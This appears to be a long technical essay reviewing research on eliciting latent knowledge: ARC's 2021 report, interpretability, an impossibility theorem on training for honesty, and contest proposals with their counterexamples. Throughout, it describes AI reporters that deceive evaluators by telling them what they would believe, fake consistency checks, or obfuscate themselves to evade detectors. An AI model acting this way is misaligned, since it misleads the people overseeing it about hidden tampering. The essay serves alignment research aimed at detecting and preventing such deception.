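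The proof concerns what is possible, and the experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) suggest that the ambiguity also occurs in practice. Researchers can look for a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour and then interpret it, or they can start from a candidate algorithm and search the activations for a part of the network that might implement it. Neither approach gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched different parts of it.

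One pragmatic response the paper discusses is to require only that an explanation let people predict or control the network. This may be enough for fixing ordinary faults, but it helps less with the perfect photograph, because "there is a diamond" and "a human would see a diamond" may predict the same answers in every scene that anyone can check. The paper also mentions a stricter approach, in which an explanation must meet several complementary criteria.

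### Deciding which interpretation is right

In the appendix, Christiano and colleagues also expected evaluators to combine different kinds of evidence. Evaluators would check whether interpretations of different parts of the network are consistent. If the neurons supposed to represent the pedestal show the diamond on it, while those supposed to represent the robber's pack show the same diamond inside, at least one interpretation is wrong. Evaluators would also judge an interpretation's structure, preferring one that seems to use a concept already in the network to one that seems to build the concept from scratch. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that both kinds of judgement amount to regularizers, since they select among interpretations that fit equally well.

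The 2021 report treats interpretability and fine-tuning as nearly the same problem. If someone could fully define the checks for a correct interpretation, a developer could use them as the objective for training a reporter, or as a recipe for a program that interprets networks automatically. Either way, the definition would be a plausible solution to ELK. If nobody can define them, researchers may still have methods that work on current networks, but they won't know whether those methods will work on more powerful ones.

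Christiano and colleagues suspected that consistency checks alone could always be cheated. If they could not, consistency would be enough to determine the truth, but people choosing between consistent accounts also seem to rely on assumptions, such as that simple models which have worked before will probably work again. They called this argument "very far from watertight". If it is right, a solution depends largely on judging that one interpretation is less of an invention than another, which is harder to define. Their intuition was that the predictor's model and the human's model both make good predictions because each corresponds somehow to reality, so a correct translation should go from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human's. But they could not specify these correspondences precisely or say why they should exist.

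A method might also work on increasingly large networks before it fails. In a deliberately crude example from the 2021 report, a method works only up to a billion parameters if the predictor is a tidy Bayes net. On a realistic, messier network it might work up to a trillion, because most of the parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. Researchers testing the method at increasing sizes would see it succeed every time until they reached the limit, and could not tell from those tests alone that the limit was near.

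The report still listed mechanistic interpretability among the ways ELK might prove easy in practice, even for arbitrarily intelligent AI. It also described a more modest hope that developers would train only weaker AI systems, on tasks that people can break down and understand, and perhaps use interpretability to make it less likely that these systems behave well only during training. The weaker systems could then help solve the harder problem. Christiano and colleagues also connected interpretability with their hope that the right match between a predictor's model and familiar things would "click into place" for people studying it. However, they did not include interpretability in their sketch of what they would do if handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare. That plan relied mainly on training many different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

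### Truth is cheap if the dictionary is free

The problem can arise even if the reporter does not imitate a human. Suppose a developer could guarantee that every reporter looks up its answers in the predictor. Each reporter would then have a kind of dictionary that assigns words such as "diamond" and "pedestal" to parts of the predictor, and would answer yes whenever a sentence was true under those assignments. Logicians call such an assignment an interpretation and define truth relative to it, so the same sentence may be true under one dictionary and false under another.

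Truth in this sense is easy to obtain. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for describing objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation. A large predictor has many parts that words could be assigned to, and the only outside check on the dictionary is the answers people gave in training. If the predictor's representation of eggs varies across the training scenes in the same way as its representation of diamonds, a dictionary that assigns "diamond" to eggs will pass. Where a person made a mistake, an incorrect dictionary can match the training answers better than the correct one, because it can interpret the mistaken answer in a way that makes it true.

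More data and a preference for simplicity should eliminate most coincidences of this kind, but a more systematic reporter would be harder to eliminate. It could work out what a person would say and then construct a dictionary under which every such answer is true, and it would still fail to report the perfect photograph.

One option is to require that answers be true of the actual vault. That requires finding out what is true of the vault, including things no human knows, which means automating science. Christiano and colleagues had already found that this might take far more computation than training the predictor. It would also answer a slightly different question, because when the predictor is wrong about something, a reporter that gives the facts will not reveal what the predictor has inferred.

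The alternative is to require that the dictionary be consistent with the predictor's own structure, which means automating interpretability. Experts could interpret small pieces of the network and then larger ones. The reporter could train on these interpretations, in the hope that it would extend the experts' methods to pieces they had never examined. The experts could also start while the predictor was still simple, note when each concept first appeared, and track it as the network grew.

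This proposal has an advantage over ordinary training because the correct label depends on what is inside the predictor. But it does not settle how the experts should choose between interpretations, and the reporter would learn any systematic mistakes they made. Following concepts from early in training would help only if the network never reorganised them so abruptly that the experts lost track. The proposal is best seen as a way to extend successful interpretability to networks too large for people to study by hand, so it depends on interpretability succeeding first.

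### Must a method work on every network?

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prize results, Mark Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a solution by a "simple trick" but had not uncovered anything like a core obstruction. He still thought a worst-case solution to the whole problem was plausible, with perhaps a one-in-three chance. He did not expect ARC to relax the goal unless it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason for failure. A commenter replied that keeping the worst-case goal was a mistake because it ruled out the most promising directions. The commenter argued that training data generally leave a model underdetermined, so the solution has to come from some assumption about structure, and no such assumption is available if a method must work for all models.

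*core assumptions of elk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection. ELK allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien, but also assumes that it knows about the diamond and that this knowledge is useful to it. According to the essay, this means assuming that "diamond" is a natural concept for both the predictor and humans, and useful to both for roughly the same reasons. If that were false, a human might see no natural difference between a direct translator and a human simulator, and the problem would have no solution. The essay points out that several proposals implicitly rely on more overlap between human concepts and the predictor's than ARC officially assumes.

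The essay also gives an example that counts against the overlap. Someone could track the footballer Lionel Messi with a hidden GPS device or by reading about him on the internet. GPS is useful because he moves continuously, so his current location narrows down where he will be shortly afterwards. The internet is useful because it has information about his tournaments and personal life. The two methods use different regularities to track the same man. An interpretability tool designed to recognise a concept by its role in one kind of reasoning might therefore miss a concept of the same thing that plays a different role.

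The worst-case standard is somewhat less demanding than the objection suggests. The breaker must use a network in which some part of the computation tracks the fact in question, which gives a researcher something to look for. The builder may also change the network's architecture and training, so a method needs to work only on networks that the builder's training could plausibly produce. It is unclear whether this is enough structure to work with. The commenter was right that a solution has to exploit some structure, but neither side had identified one that all the relevant networks would share.

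Interpretability researchers typically start instead from the networks that exist, try to find out how those networks organise their knowledge, and aim to extend the results as models improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the aim as identifying what information a model contains and explaining how the model transforms and combines it from layer to layer. Circuits are one framework for this, though the survey notes that others are possible. In the 1990s, for instance, researchers studied networks that read a sentence step by step. They sorted each network's internal states into a small number of categories and described the network as a machine that moves from one category to another.

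This approach lets researchers discover structure instead of having to guess it. If real networks encode facts about their surroundings in simple ways, the worst-case counterexamples may never arise. Christiano and colleagues accepted this possibility, but they thought the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of the problems they worried about.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how interpretability fails as models become more capable. If concepts gradually become harder to read, researchers should notice and have time to respond. But if a network can keep looking readable while the readings become wrong, experience with earlier networks offers much less protection. The two approaches can help each other, because experimenters can use a worked-out counterexample to decide what kind of failure to measure.

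### What feedback on answers can guarantee

The need to look inside a network also depends on how far a developer can get without doing so. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied this mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets that also include an agent's decisions and its utility, the score it receives. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when making it. They used one diagram for the real environment and another for the agent's beliefs about it.

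This allows a precise distinction between truth and honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the environment. For a question about a variable Y, the honest answer is

the value y that maximizes P_agent(Y = y | what the agent observes)

or in other words the agent's best guess. The paper illustrates the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes somebody has bribed them, and so rejects a correct call. That referee is also honest and not truthful, because of a bad model of the world and not because of bad information.

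The paper's positive result is that honest answers and truthful answers are the same when the agent's observations are enough to identify the true value of Y and the agent is sufficiently capable, because its best guesses are then always correct. More generally, an agent rewarded for telling the truth does best by giving its best guess, even if the guess is sometimes wrong. Developers who could always check the truth could therefore reward honesty by rewarding correct answers.

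With ELK, however, developers cannot check everything they want to ask about, and access to the data may not be enough. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its laser scans to a human, who sees every point but cannot make sense of them, while the drone's AI can infer the shapes of nearby objects. An interpretability researcher looking at activations is in much the same position. The evaluator, whether a person or some other mechanism, can reward only the answer that matches its own best guess.

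Random mistakes by the evaluator may do little harm. Suppose the evaluator marks the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question as correct 10 per cent of the time, at random. An agent that knows the truth still earns the reward nine times in ten by answering honestly, and only once in ten by lying. Now suppose the evaluator is always wrong about perfect photographs and always right otherwise. The agent then earns the most by lying about perfect photographs and telling the truth about everything else. The paper proves that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent (one that acts optimally however the environment shifts) will be dishonest. The paper calls such an agent an evaluation simulator, a generalised version of the human simulator.

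Most of the 2021 report assumed perfect labels, and the paper's impossibility theorem covers this case too. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training conditions, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. As with the two reporters in the vault, the feedback favours neither.

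The paper's title is broader than this theorem. The theorem shows that a certain kind of training cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not establish how often the training would go wrong. It also does not cover strategies that reliably favor some agents over others that do equally well in training, as a good regularizer would. And it assumes that the agent and the developers use the same variables, so it does not address ontology mismatch. This assumption makes the result more telling for ELK, because it means that feedback on answers alone cannot guarantee honest reporting even when every human concept has an exact counterpart in the agent's model.

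Christiano and colleagues had reached the same view informally. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods to provide feedback. Training could then favor one well-behaved agent over another, if developers could specify which internal differences to reward.

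## Penalties based on the predictor's internal computation

In 2021, after their attempts to improve the training data failed, Christiano and colleagues tried to specify internal differences that training could reward. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator works from the finished footage, so the two reporters may compute the same answers differently. A developer may be able to measure that difference even in scenes where both reporters are right.

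These methods all keep the objective used for the complexity penalty, the error on the questions plus λ times a penalty, and change only what the penalty measures. The penalty can depend on the question, the predictor's internal state and the reporter's parameters. The other versions penalize computing time, reading the predictor's late results, working with too many different predictors, and giving inconsistent answers across scenes. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center warned entrants that a breaker will usually suggest that "you get what you train for", meaning a reporter that chooses its answers to minimize the loss. Most of the counterexamples below are of this kind.

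### Charging for computing time

The human simulator must do inference in the whole human model to answer even one question. Looking up an answer seems to take much less work, so a developer could penalize the reporter for the time it takes. This requires a reporter whose parameters control how long it runs. The developer would calculate the time from the network's design and the input instead of measuring it with a clock, because gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the parameters.

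This penalty, like the complexity penalty, seems to fail when the predictor is big enough. Suppose inference in the human model takes a billion steps, and the translator has to read one in every thousand of a predictor's 10¹³ variables. The translator then needs ten billion steps, so the penalty favors inference in the human model. In the Game of Life version, the translator has to compare every cell of an object's pattern with the grid, while people's observations become coarser as the objects grow.

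However, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation only if the inference is easy. Suppose a person operating the vault tampers with the camera by using three of its hundred software vulnerabilities in a particular order. There are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 such sequences, and a simulator that starts from the footage may have to try many of them. If the predictor has already identified the right sequence, the translator can reuse that work. The translator could keep this advantage as the predictor grows.

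The breaker answers that the training questions may never require inference this hard. Some inference problems are hard enough, such as decrypting a message. But the predictor could not decrypt the message either, so the translator would have nothing to look up. The builder needs scenes that are very hard to work out from the footage but that the predictor has already worked out. Looking up the answer must also save more time than any other change to the simulator would.

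Christiano and colleagues were much more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the earlier ones, and could not rule out that a clever set of training scenes would meet these conditions. The contest rules also allowed for this possibility. Entrants had to assume that a person asking questions could not think of hard enough ones, but the designer of the training method might still find a trick for generating them.

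### Charging for late results

The reporters also differ in how early they can answer. The predictor computes the predicted footage last, or furthest "downstream". The simulator needs this footage, whereas the translator needs only the earlier variables that describe the diamond.

To use this difference, a developer lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, then penalizes it for all the computation needed to produce them. This resembles attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring those attached to earlier layers. The developer must also penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation without penalty.

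cost of an answer = predictor's computation up to the last activation read + reporter's own computation

This assumes that the predictor computes its variables one after another. In ARC's simpler sketch of the method, the predictor uses random numbers to sample a possible course of events, and the reporter receives those random numbers instead of the result. To use a late variable, the reporter has to recompute everything that leads up to it, so an ordinary penalty on computation time is enough.

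Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond ten seconds into a one-minute video. The screen rips at fifty seconds. The translator can answer "no" once the predictor has computed the first ten seconds. The simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed the rest, because a person's answer depends on whether the screen rips.

Some evidence from language models supports the intuition that the truth is available before the final output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes, small classifiers that read a fact from a network's activations, usually recovered the correct answer regardless of the model's output, especially in the middle layers. However, these errors come from a keyword rather than a person's mistaken view of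 a scene, so the experiment does not show whether the truth is available before a model predicts what people will believe.

The breaker's counterexample depends on that order. When the predictor's computation takes a lot of compute, the reporter that uses the least compute reads it a little at a time, looking for any argument that settles the answer early, and stops as soon as it can answer. Ideally, the reporter would answer "the diamond is there" only after finding an argument that the diamond really is there. But it can stop sooner if it also accepts an argument that people will *believe* the diamond is there. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training set, training may favour it.

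Now suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that anyone watching will think the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. The reporter with the shortcut can immediately answer that the diamond is safe, but the translator can't answer until the predictor has computed what the robber does next.

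The shortcut saves time in a training scene only if its answer also matches the label. In this story, that happens when somebody tampers with the camera and then leaves the diamond alone. One commenter objected that the counterexample therefore requires tampering in the training data, and sketched a variant that works without it. Contest entrants later proposed other ways to limit what the reporter reads. For the proposals that let the reporter choose what to read, the Alignment Research Center found a counterexample with the same structure.

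### Charging for working with other predictors

A translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To tell whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If the predictor stored its information differently, the answers would be gibberish. The human simulator needs to find only the video, so it would keep giving sensible answers with any predictor that represents video in the same way. This suggests a penalty proportional to

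log(number of predictors the reporter works well with)

on top of a charge for complexity or time.

Christiano and colleagues justified this penalty by arguing that someone who already knows the human model can learn a good deal about the predictor from how the predictor's model corresponds to it. The translator's parameters could therefore help describe the predictor as well as translate it. Describing the predictor and translator together might then take less information than describing the predictor and simulator together, even if the translator is larger than the simulator.

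Nobody can count all the possible predictors, so ARC's algorithm estimates how hard it is to find a simpler one that suits the same reporter. It starts from the real predictor and trains an alternative to be as simple as possible while people still find the reporter's answers plausible, given the alternative's predicted footage. If both predictors pass that test perfectly, then

penalty = size of the real predictor − size of the alternative + size of the reporter

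The sizes below are invented for illustration. A "checking simulator" is a human simulator that has memorized the real predictor and gives nonsense answers if attached to any other predictor.

| Real predictor | Reporter | Reporter's size | Alternative's size | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size 100 | Translator | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Size 100 | Simulator | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Size 100 | Checking simulator | 110 | 100 | 110 |
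| Size 5 | Translator | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Size 5 | Simulator | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| Size 5 | Checking simulator | 15 | 5 | 15 |

The translator wins with the large predictor because it determines most of the predictor's details, but with the small predictor there is too little to save. ARC's counterexample is the checking simulator, which works with exactly one predictor and so gets the greatest possible reward for being specific. It needs little extra computation because one random spot check before each answer is enough. Only memorizing the predictor can add much to the simulator's complexity, and it adds little if the predictor is simple to describe.

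With ARC's formula, the ordinary simulator does slightly better still, because memorizing the predictor adds at least as much to the penalty as it removes. This result depends on weighting the terms equally, which ARC said was necessary. If the reduction counted double, the checking simulator would beat the ordinary one by 15 to 16 on the small predictor, and both would still beat the translator.

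A predictor can be simple to describe and still have an enormous number of variables. A model of atoms applies the same few laws to every atom, so its description stays short however many atoms there are. Such a predictor can also defeat the complexity and time penalties. A realistic predictor may not be this simple, since it also has to represent which arrangements of atoms are likely, including the ones that make up people. ARC doubted that this extra information would make the method work, because the simulator describes how people answer questions as fully as the translator does. The translator would have to gain its advantage from the rest of the predictor. ARC did not consider the question settled.

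It is also hard to define "works well". If people check only whether answers look plausible, the simplest alternative may be a predictor that is certain nothing interesting ever happens. That predictor would work equally well with the translator and the simulator, so the penalty would not separate them. ARC therefore wanted to check conditional probabilities too, such as how likely the diamond is to be there in a minute if it is there now.

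Two contest entries tried to catch the checking simulator by also penalizing any reporter that could be *easily converted* into one that works with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that the checking simulator could be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that it gives the same answers but is hard to alter for another use. If human simulation is much simpler than translation, the scrambled version could still be simpler than translation.

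### Comparing answers across scenes

All the methods so far judge a reporter one scene at a time. People could instead look for patterns in its answers about many scenes. If two scenes have nearly the same actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other, a human simulator will report tampering only in the first. This inconsistency is suspicious even though each answer looks reasonable alone.

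To turn this into a penalty, the developer runs the predictor on many inputs, asks the reporter the same set of questions about each, and tallies the answers. A person then judges how implausible the resulting probabilities are. The hope is that giving consistent false answers would take more computation than answering honestly, because the reporter has no information about which other scenes the developer will compare with the present one, and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

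Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. A weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. A single prover can work out the most convincing answers using a moderate amount of memory, which limits the claims that an honest prover can establish. Two provers who cannot communicate must agree in advance on a story that fits every possible pair of questions, because neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. They generally cannot find such a story even in exponential time, so honesty is the best strategy for a much wider class of problems.

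Their numerical example concerns a subtler pattern. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond looks safe. X is an innocuous-looking action, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera, so it assigns tampering a 49 per cent probability when X occurs. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still assign tampering a 1 per cent probability.

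Assume that tampering and stopping the robber are independent, and that the diamond looks safe if either occurs. Write P_H for the human's probabilities and P_AI for the predictor's. When X occurs,

P_H(looks safe) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

P_AI(looks safe) = 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.51%

The simulator takes the footage from the predictor and the explanation from the human model. In the human model, if the diamond looks safe, there is a 0.01 / 0.0199 = 50.25 per cent chance of tampering and the same chance that the diamond is really safe. The chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0199 = 0.50 per cent. The simulator's answers are these chances multiplied by the predictor's 49.51 per cent chance that the diamond looks safe.

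| When X occurs | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | 6.2% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |

The 2021 report gives the simulator's chance of both as 0.5 per cent, about twice the correct figure. The report seems to omit the last multiplication, since 0.5 per cent matches the chance of both *given that the diamond looks safe*. The mistake does not affect the argument, and correcting it makes the pattern slightly stronger.

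Tampering and real safety are each enough to explain why the diamond looks safe, so a person who accepts one explanation no longer needs the other. Across many scenes, the simulator therefore reports the two together much less often than chance would suggest. The translator's answers don't show this pattern, so a developer could penalize answers that do.

The simulator can also report tampering and real safety together more often than expected by chance. Suppose people give each a 50 per cent chance, and so expect the diamond to look safe 75 per cent of the time, but the predictor gives a probability of 30 per cent. The simulator then reports each event 20 per cent of the time and both together 10 per cent, instead of the 4 per cent expected by chance. The developer therefore first has to use the tallies to find out whether people over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe.

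A footnote in the 2021 report makes the stronger claim that whenever the predictor assigns a higher probability than humans do to the diamond looking safe, the simulator will show a larger negative correlation than the translator, even if the two events are not independent. A commenter pointed out that this cannot be right in general. The simulator's answers depend on the human's beliefs and on how often the diamond looks safe, but not on how the two events are related in the predictor's model.

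A small change to the example confirms this. Suppose that when X occurs, the vault tampers 25 per cent of the time and stops the robber 25 per cent of the time, but never does both. The translator reports both events 0 per cent of the time, which is 6.25 percentage points below what independence would give. The simulator's shortfall is 6.06 points if human beliefs are the same as before, and only 1.6 points if people instead expect the vault to stop the robber 10 per cent of the time. In both cases the penalty would be larger for the honest translator.

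Someone replied that such cases do exist, for instance when somebody in the environment deliberately causes them, but that they should be rare. They argued that people should overestimate how positively related events are about as often as they underestimate it, so the errors should roughly cancel over many checks. The commenter was satisfied with this answer. The penalty may therefore work on average, but the footnote's "always" is wrong.

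### Faking consistency

A penalty that reliably caught the human simulator would still miss some bad reporters. One of these could start with the simulator's answers, search for correlations that would look suspicious, and adjust the answers to push those correlations the other way without changing the predicted footage. Because it can overcorrect, it might look more consistent than the translator. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this problem ruled out the approach.

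This kind of cheating takes a lot of computation if the reporter has to run the whole predictor on many inputs to find out where people are wrong. But a model of intermediate size might be enough. In ARC's example, the human model has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N, and the predictor has size 10¹² × N. If the computation per run is proportional to model size, a million runs of the intermediate model would take only 1/500,000 as much computation as one run of the predictor, so cheating could take less computation than translating.

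The counterexample assumes that such an intermediate model exists and makes the relevant corrections, which need not be true of a real predictor. ARC still considered it quite possible that some consistency check would give the translator a large advantage in computing time. In the contest rules, the Alignment Research Center named checks of this kind as the most plausible way for a penalty on behaviour alone to succeed. (A later idea, to ask *why* a reporter is consistent, led towards mechanistic anomaly detection.)

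The penalties might be useful even if none of them makes honesty the best strategy. They might force a bad reporter to compute the direct translation internally because doing so saves time, and then combine it with shortcuts such as stopping early when people are sure to be fooled. If a developer knew the shortcuts, they could train a translator to score well in combination with them, then remove the shortcuts.

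The shortcuts will generally be unknown, so ARC suggested finding them with imitative generalization. People with AI help would try to get the best possible score in training, and the search would supply whatever information helped them most, which might include the translator. The same people would then use that information to answer questions as truthfully as they could. This works only if the search finds shortcuts as well as ordinary training does and presents them in a form people can use, which might take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that better penalties could force reporters into this position, but gave it less than a 50 per cent chance.

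### What to do without a solution

Without a penalty that works in the worst case, Christiano and colleagues would fall back on their emergency plan. They would train many reporters with different penalties, network designs and training data, and heed a warning of tampering even if only one reporter gives it.

They would trust a minority of reporters that raised an alarm because they thought a reporter that does well in training and badly elsewhere is probably doing something like human simulation. Its mistakes will then tend to be things a person would say. If nineteen reporters say the diamond is safe and one says somebody has tampered with the camera, the nineteen may all be repeating what a person would conclude from the footage. The twentieth has said something a person would not, so its answer most likely comes from the predictor's own knowledge. This reasoning fails if training rewards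 any of the reporters for saying alarming things or for disagreeing with the others.

The developer then needs only one reporter to flag each problem. If each of twenty reporters had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a direct translator, the chance of having at least one would be 88 per cent. But the chances would not be independent, because the reporters share a predictor and perhaps the same labellers, and every penalty could favour the simulator. Using more reporters also produces more false alarms. If each of the twenty wrongly flagged 1 per cent of safe plans, independently of the others, the developer would reject about 18 per cent of safe plans.

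The rule also lets a developer try risky variations, since a penalty that accidentally favours the simulator spoils only some of the reporters. ARC would include the penalty for late results, and penalties that combine specificity, complexity and time with different weights on speed. It would use the strongest consistency checks available, and scenes that are hard to fake but easy to describe for anyone who knows what happened. ARC has no good recipe for producing such scenes, so it would rely on highly skilled labellers to invent them. Some reporters would learn from extremely careful labels and others from harder, riskier examples. Some would use data hidden from the predictor, so that the predictor had less information about what the human evaluators could detect.

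Requiring the reporters to agree would remove most of this protection. Several contest entries proposed this requirement. The Alignment Research Center replied that agreement helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that getting even one direct translator would provide most of the value. If training favours certain human simulators, selecting for agreement will probably favour them further.

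ARC thought the whole plan could plausibly work for ontology identification and other straightforward cases, but would "almost certainly" break down for large enough models that do their own learning or planning. Without the group of reporters, ARC would have recommended a much more conservative approach. Given more time, it would have tested each method by training on weaker data and checking the results against evaluators held in reserve.

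*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of probes on the Llama 3.1 language models, combining the probes' scores in a weighted sum. Some of the tests used data in which another feature was easier to pick up than the truth. One kind of group avoided confusing truth with political leaning on a set of political claims, but the same kind confused truth with toxicity on a set of online comments. Across the tests, groups sometimes did better than other methods, but not reliably. These results do not test ARC's rule, because many reassuring scores can outweigh one alarm in a weighted sum. They do suggest that a developer cannot count on a varied group of probes to pick out the truth when something else in the data is easier to find.

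## Contest proposals that restrict or inspect the reporter

Contest entrants already knew ARC's own penalties and how a breaker defeats them. The penalty on late results rests on the idea that a human simulator needs the footage and a direct translator does not. Many entrants kept this idea and looked for a better way to exploit it. Others searched the reporter for signs of a human model, or rewarded answers that gave a second network information about the predictor. An honourable mention, unlike a prize, usually meant that the breaker could defeat the entry without a substantially new assumption.

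### Limiting what the reporter reads

The simplest entries penalize a reporter for the number of activations it depends on, in the hope that a translator needs only the few that describe the diamond. A variant adds a "reconstructor", a network that receives the same activations as the reporter and predicts parts of the footage from them. The reporter's penalty grows with the accuracy of those predictions. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes for proposals in this family, which it lists under Bryan Chen, Jacob Hilton, Holden Karnofsky, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis. Many entries combined several versions of the idea, and each version fails for a different reason.

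If the reporter can choose what to read as it goes, it can use the same shortcut that defeats the penalty on late results, stopping as soon as it has worked out what people will believe. The reconstructor doesn't prevent this, because an activation showing that the camera is replaying an old recording can reveal what the person will conclude without revealing what the recording looks like. This counterexample was nearly the same as the earlier one, so ARC was unsure whether an entry that failed on it deserved a prize. Most of the entries had other components that took more work to defeat.

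A developer could instead fix in advance a small set of activations that the reporter may read for each question. In the Game of Life, these might be the cells around one place at one time. The breaker's answer is a predictor that stores its beliefs as a list of claims in some internal language, with no fixed place for any kind of fact. The position of the claim about the diamond depends on what else the predictor recorded and in what order, or on details that amount to chance. If the claim lands at random in one of 10,000 places and the reporter may read only 100, an honest reporter finds it 1 per cent of the time, which is too rarely to do its job. Letting the reporter search the list would fix that, but the reporter would then once again be choosing which activations to read.

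One proposal drops activations at random to produce many reporters, in the hope that some receive enough activations to translate but not enough to simulate a person. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose traces of the footage are spread so widely through the predictor that any 100 activations are enough to simulate a person, while translation needs at least 1,000, though any 1,000 will do. Then every subset that allows translation also allows simulation.

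That counterexample depends on the traces being everywhere. Suppose simulation needed three particular activations, translation needed twenty others, and each reporter received each activation with a probability of one half. Seven in eight of the subsets that allowed translation would then block simulation. But only about one subset in a million would allow translation, and about 150,000 subsets would allow simulation for every one that allowed translation alone. ARC thought cleverer patterns of dropping activations might do better, but expected the same counterexamples to apply.

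### Compressing the predictor's state

All these limits treat each activation as something to keep or discard whole. Other entries gave the job to a second model, a compressor, which can combine activations freely. It turns the predictor's state into a shorter summary Z, and the reporter sees only Z. Training minimizes

error on a large set of questions S, answered from Z + λ × size of Z

or replaces the size of Z with a reconstructor's success at rebuilding the footage from it. The hope is that Z will still contain the facts, so that honest answers remain a good strategy, but will leave the reporter too uncertain about the footage to work out what a person would think.

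The breaker points out that the compressor has access to everything, so it can simulate the person, work out how they would answer the questions in S, and store only those answers, including all of the person's mistakes. The most efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a combination of answers with probability p. If S has three yes-or-no questions and only four combinations of answers ever occur in the human model, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, their codes take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, or 1.75 bits on average. A summary that let the reporter look up the diamond among the predictor's points in space would be far longer. The reconstructor also detects no problem, since Z contains only the answers.

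The Alignment Research Center was not sure that any real compressor could do this. The naive method has to list every possible world to find the probability of each combination of answers, and forty independent yes-or-no facts make about 1.1 trillion worlds. In some settings, efficient methods can get close to the best code, but assuming that such a method exists is a further pessimistic assumption about the world. ARC gave prizes to Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and to an entrant called "P", and conceded that compression "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". In practice, it expected the best compressor to do something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. That would improve on a pure simulator, but a developer would still need to know where the compressor was doing each.

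### Looking for a model of people inside the reporter

A human simulator has to contain some description of how people think, and several entrants proposed to look for it. They suggested training an auxiliary model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations and seeing how well it does, measuring how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people well, or comparing the reporter's structure with that of a model known to predict people. All three methods need a definition of predicting people that differs from answering the training questions correctly, because a translator also answers those questions correctly. Entrants could use the answers people give when they are unsure, which the training set leaves out, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

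An entry by McCarter, which received an honourable mention, shows how this might work inside the network. A developer first trains a human simulator on purpose, by having it predict how people explain their answers. A detector then tries to guess the simulator's activations from the reporter's. The two networks train against each other, with the detector trying to guess well and the reporter minimizing

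error on the questions + λ × accuracy of the detector

McCarter called the intended result "mind-blindness". A penalty on the reporter's outputs would be easy to satisfy, since a reporter can predict people badly while still containing a good model of them. McCarter expected it to be harder to run a simulation on real inputs without leaving a trace in the activations, but had not fully checked the entry against the known counterexamples. The penalty also seems to fall partly on the translator, because in an ordinary scene the translator and the simulator both represent the diamond as being there, so a detector can infer something about one from the other.

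ARC answered the whole group with a scrambled simulator, in this case one whose workings are useless for any other prediction about people. It also used the scrambled simulator against reporters that convert easily to other predictors. ARC's extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, a proposed cryptographic technique that rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. Much weaker scrambling would be enough against the actual entries. ARC gave this group only honourable mentions.

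In the comments on the results, one reader objected that the technique takes an absurd amount of computing resources. In a 2017 experiment, obfuscating a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. For a standard encryption routine, the estimates were 18 million gigabytes and about 272 years for each run. The reply was that if obfuscation is possible at all, it can be done with only a constant-factor increase in computation. In the worst case, translation can be arbitrarily more complex than simulation. If obfuscation makes a simulator a thousand times more complex, and translation is a million times more complex than simulation, the obfuscated simulator is still a thousand times simpler than the translator.

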